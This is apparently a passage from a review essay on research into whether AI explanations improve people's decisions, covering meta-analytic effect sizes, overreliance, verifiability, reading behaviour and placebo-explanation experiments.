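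In a recent experiment on used-car prices, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points. With that spread, an effect of 0.52 is about 6 points and an effect of 0.09 is about one point. The two comparisons use partly different studies, so one effect shouldn't be subtracted from the other, but most of the benefit clearly comes from the AI's advice rather than the explanation.

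Even the one point may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger effects. A study has a high risk of bias if flaws such as poor random assignment or selective reporting could have distorted its result. Explanations added 0.05 standard deviations in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four studies were at high risk, but without them the average falls to 0.07, and its confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. This pattern did not appear in the comparison with no AI, where the low-risk studies had, if anything, the larger effect.

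Chance would produce only about half of the variation between results in the comparison with AI alone. Removing five unusual results eliminated most of the excess variation and left the average at 0.10. Explanations therefore seem to have little effect in most settings and a large effect, good or bad, in a few.

The kind of explanation did not clearly matter. The average gain over AI alone was 0.11 for explanations that pointed to features, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for changes to the input, and these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Haag's conclusion that the kind of explanation has no systematic effect is a little too strong, because the interval for changes to the input runs from −0.26 to 0.21. The categories are also too broad to show whether a rule is better than a trade-off, since rules like those Anchors produces are grouped with changes to the input.

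### More agreement, right or wrong

An older experiment helps explain why the average is so small. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier reports of a benefit came from tasks where the AI was much better than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations had brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but using the AI alone would have been more accurate.

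Bansal's team therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered LSAT questions. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. No explanation, including those the researchers wrote themselves, significantly improved on showing just the recommendation and confidence.

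Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, this made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews, highlighting raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less.

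### How accuracy can rise without better judgment

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, from November 2026, provides evidence on this finding with a newer AI. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 based on photographs and technical specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that GPT-5.1 would be right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also read its reasons.

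| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The first difference is statistically significant and the second is not (p = 0.515). Because three quarters of the advice was correct, the first counts three times as much toward the overall score:

Change in accuracy = (0.75 × 4.7) − (0.25 × 2.3) = 3.5 − 0.6 = 2.9 points

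As Schoeffer's example showed, simply agreeing more often can produce such a gain. Suppose an explanation makes people follow all advice *d* points more often, right or wrong, and the AI is right a share *p* of the time. Then:

Change in accuracy = (p × d) − ((1 − p) × d) = (2p − 1) × d

If *d* is 4 points, the same reader behavior raises accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right 75% of the time, leaves it unchanged when the AI is right 50% of the time, and lowers it by 0.8 points when the AI is right 40% of the time.

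More agreement was helpful in this experiment because accepting every recommendation would have given a score of 75%, while the groups averaged between 62% and 67%. But a seller of a less accurate program could not expect the same benefit from adding explanations. The explanations may in fact have reduced overrides of wrong advice. Each person saw only four wrong recommendations, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 8 points to a rise of about 4.

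Showing some participants separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, as well as the combined one, had a clearer drawback. These participants followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The effect came from the cars on which the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, overrides of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25%, although the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed than when they conflicted. People seem to have treated the two verdicts as independent evidence, but both came from the same model.

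### Ratings and performance

Another older result concerns how researchers choose between explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave its answer and explained it with either a list of the main ingredients it had recognized or four photographs of similar meals. Each of the 65 people who saw explanations used both kinds.

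| | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most participants also preferred the AI that listed ingredients and found it more helpful, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the version that left users more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

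The ratings also depended on the task. When 183 other people predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own, they trusted it more when it showed them similar meals, and the two explanations led to equally good predictions. Buçinca and colleagues think predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it. Asking people to think aloud may have the same effect, since eight of the 11 people who did so preferred the explanation with similar meals. The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

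Schemmer, using hotel reviews, and Baer, using heat maps, later found similar mismatches between ratings and performance. Haag's meta-analysis excludes experiments in which people only predict what a model will do. It includes Buçinca's experiment on meals, but only the version that showed people similar meals, which had worked better when the AI's advice was wrong.

### What it costs to check

Even if explanations usually do little, they may do more under some conditions. The medical studies suggested that readers' expertise and the order in which they see the advice may matter. Hearing both sides may also matter. Two theories focus on how the reader checks the answer.

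Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, so describing the AI's reasoning is not enough. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation, which would account for the small average effect. For instance, highlighting words in a hotel review can't establish that the writer never stayed there.

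*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, considers how much effort it takes to do a task alone and to check an explanation. The paper presents evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without a design that forces people to think, such as making them answer before they see the AI's answer.

A rough calculation, with invented figures, puts the two ideas together:

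Value of checking = (chance the AI is wrong) × (chance the check reveals it) × (cost of the mistake)

Suppose a loan officer uses a program that is wrong 10% of the time, and each mistake costs her an hour to put right. If checking the explanation reveals half of the mistakes, it saves her 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes per application on average. An explanation she can check in one minute is worth reading, and one that takes ten minutes isn't. If the explanation only highlights "income" and "debt", and checking it reveals one mistake in 20, it saves her 18 seconds. Ignoring it would then be sensible. (A bank that bears the cost of a bad loan may disagree with an officer who doesn't.)

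Sukkerd's robot explanations did well in both respects because a reader could quickly compare the proposed route with the rejected ones. But verifiability is a poor standard for someone like CK, who needed to know what had caused a decision.

Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. If a car buyer knows that the AI is usually more accurate than she is, accepting its advice may be the right strategy, even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

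### Whether people read explanations

Even an explanation that is easy to check doesn't help people who don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted which Portuguese university students would drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

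That figure exaggerates how careless people were. The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well, and it appeared in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested. But other measurements also suggest that participants read quickly. They gave their final answer in under five seconds in 44.8% of cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

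Skipping an explanation that supports what a person already thinks saves time, but it makes explanations least likely to help when the person and the AI have made the same mistake. Schemmer's two ratios leave out these cases, so they would not reveal the problem.

When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. They spent the most time on text, but longer reading did not always go with better judgment. Participants with no experience of AI who saw text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues had set out to test other questions and analyzed reading habits only after seeing the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm these patterns.

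### Evidence next to the advice

People looked much more closely in a fact-checking study by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two source documents that they could open on the same screen. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A document traced this to a misleading quotation and gave the original, according to which a well-placed windmill could generate that much within three years. A reader could check the AI's verdict against that passage in seconds.

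Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies that linked to sources on other websites, 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. It made no detectable difference whether they saw reasons for the verdict, reasons for the AI's uncertainty, or neither.

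The gap between 73.4% and 35.7% is far larger than the gap in the car experiment, where people with explanations followed 74.6% of correct advice and 62.3% of wrong advice. Fok and Weld would predict this, but the studies differ in other ways. In the study with documents, the alternative to accepting a verdict was to "do more research", which is easier to choose than the opposite verdict. Because every group could open the documents, we also can't tell from this study how much they helped. A direct test would be to give the documents to only half of the participants.

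Explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Warren and colleagues suggest that participants often found the explanation sufficient. Stopping there saved effort, but it leaves a reader dependent on the AI having quoted its sources fairly. Opening the documents did not guarantee careful checking either. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

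### Placebo explanations

Some of an explanation's effect may come from its mere presence. Researchers can test this with a placebo explanation, which looks like a reason but contains no useful information. For example, a bank might tell an applicant, "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria for approval."

The control works like a sugar pill in a drug trial. In an invented example, average trust in the bank's program is 4.0 without an explanation, 4.6 with a placebo and 4.7 with a real explanation. Without the placebo group, researchers would attribute the whole 0.7-point gain to the explanation's content, when 0.6 points came from having any explanation at all.

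Two experiments described earlier come close to this design. In the experiment by Landes and colleagues, a recommendation padded with a neutral summary moved people's answers nearly as far as one with good reasons. In Warren's, the group given no explanations read a sentence that only repeated the AI's verdict and certainty, but still rated this "explanation" 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.98 and 5.12 for the real ones.

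*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) used placebo explanations, with language models instead of people as readers. A program predicted a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the predictions, then acted as readers and estimated how far off each prediction was. Each placebo was an explanation written for a different week.

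| | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Placebo | 45.8% | 3.90 |
| Real explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Real explanations raised confidence (p = 0.002), and the placebo's effect was borderline (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. The results are compatible with that, but because the placebo fell between the other two conditions, they don't rule out a smaller effect of content. The models also already had the figures that the explanations put into words, so even a good explanation could add little new information.

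It is unknown whether people would respond the same way. The labels that changed people's ratings in Nahar's experiment made little difference to language models, so people and language models are not interchangeable as readers.

The same study found that explanations had one clear effect on accuracy, which was harmful. The researchers fed the forecasting program false figures for past electricity use, too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The models identified 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations described how the program had used the false figures but included no warning that the figures made no sense for the season.
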